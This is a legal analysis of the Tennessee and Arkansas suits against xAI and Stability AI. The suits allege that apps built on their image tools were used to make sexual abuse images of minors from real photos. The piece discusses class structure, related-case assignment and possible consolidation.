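The three Tennessee teenagers' case against xAI may be weaker than it first appeared. Lieff Cabraser's original March complaint accused xAI of licensing its technology to outside companies, often abroad, whose apps let customers make abuse images with Grok. In July the teenagers' lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant, and the new complaint says the app on the offender's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". This doesn't clear xAI, because an app can use more than one company's model, but xAI will surely ask whether Grok made those pictures.

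The two plaintiffs who joined in July have a more direct claim, because the men who abused their photographs allegedly used Grok itself. Jane Doe 4's stepfather died two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so his prosecution cannot delay her part of the suit. The amended complaint proposes one nationwide class against xAI and another against Stability AI, with Tennessee subclasses for each.

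Families in Arkansas have sued separately. On 23 July Potts Law Firm (2026) announced a suit against xAI and X Corp. in the state's eastern federal district, No. 4:26-cv-750. A photographer from Bentonville faces felony charges in a related investigation, and the family alleges that someone used xAI's technology to turn real photographs of their child into CSAM. By mid-August the firm had filed its fourth suit against xAI, in the western district, for a 16-year-old boy. The firm describes these as suits for individual families, so the families aren't competing with Jane Doe 1 to represent a class, but their suits weaken her argument that victims need a class action. xAI also has a better case for pausing the suit linked to the photographer, if that child is a victim in his prosecution.

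No court is known to have joined Jane Doe 1's suit with any of the others. The plaintiffs in the March suit asked the court to treat their case as related to an earlier one, according to AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp*. A court can assign related cases to the same judge without merging them. The March and August classes overlap, which is a strong reason to relate those two suits. The judge could then consolidate them or pause one.

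The California court can't take over the Arkansas suits, but a panel of federal judges can send similar cases from around the country to one judge, who would handle everything before trial. There is no public sign that anyone has asked for this. Grouping the cases would spare xAI from handing over the same records on Grok's filters several times. It might also draw attention away from Jane Doe 1's training claim, because no other known plaintiff says xAI trained Grok on pictures of her own abuse.
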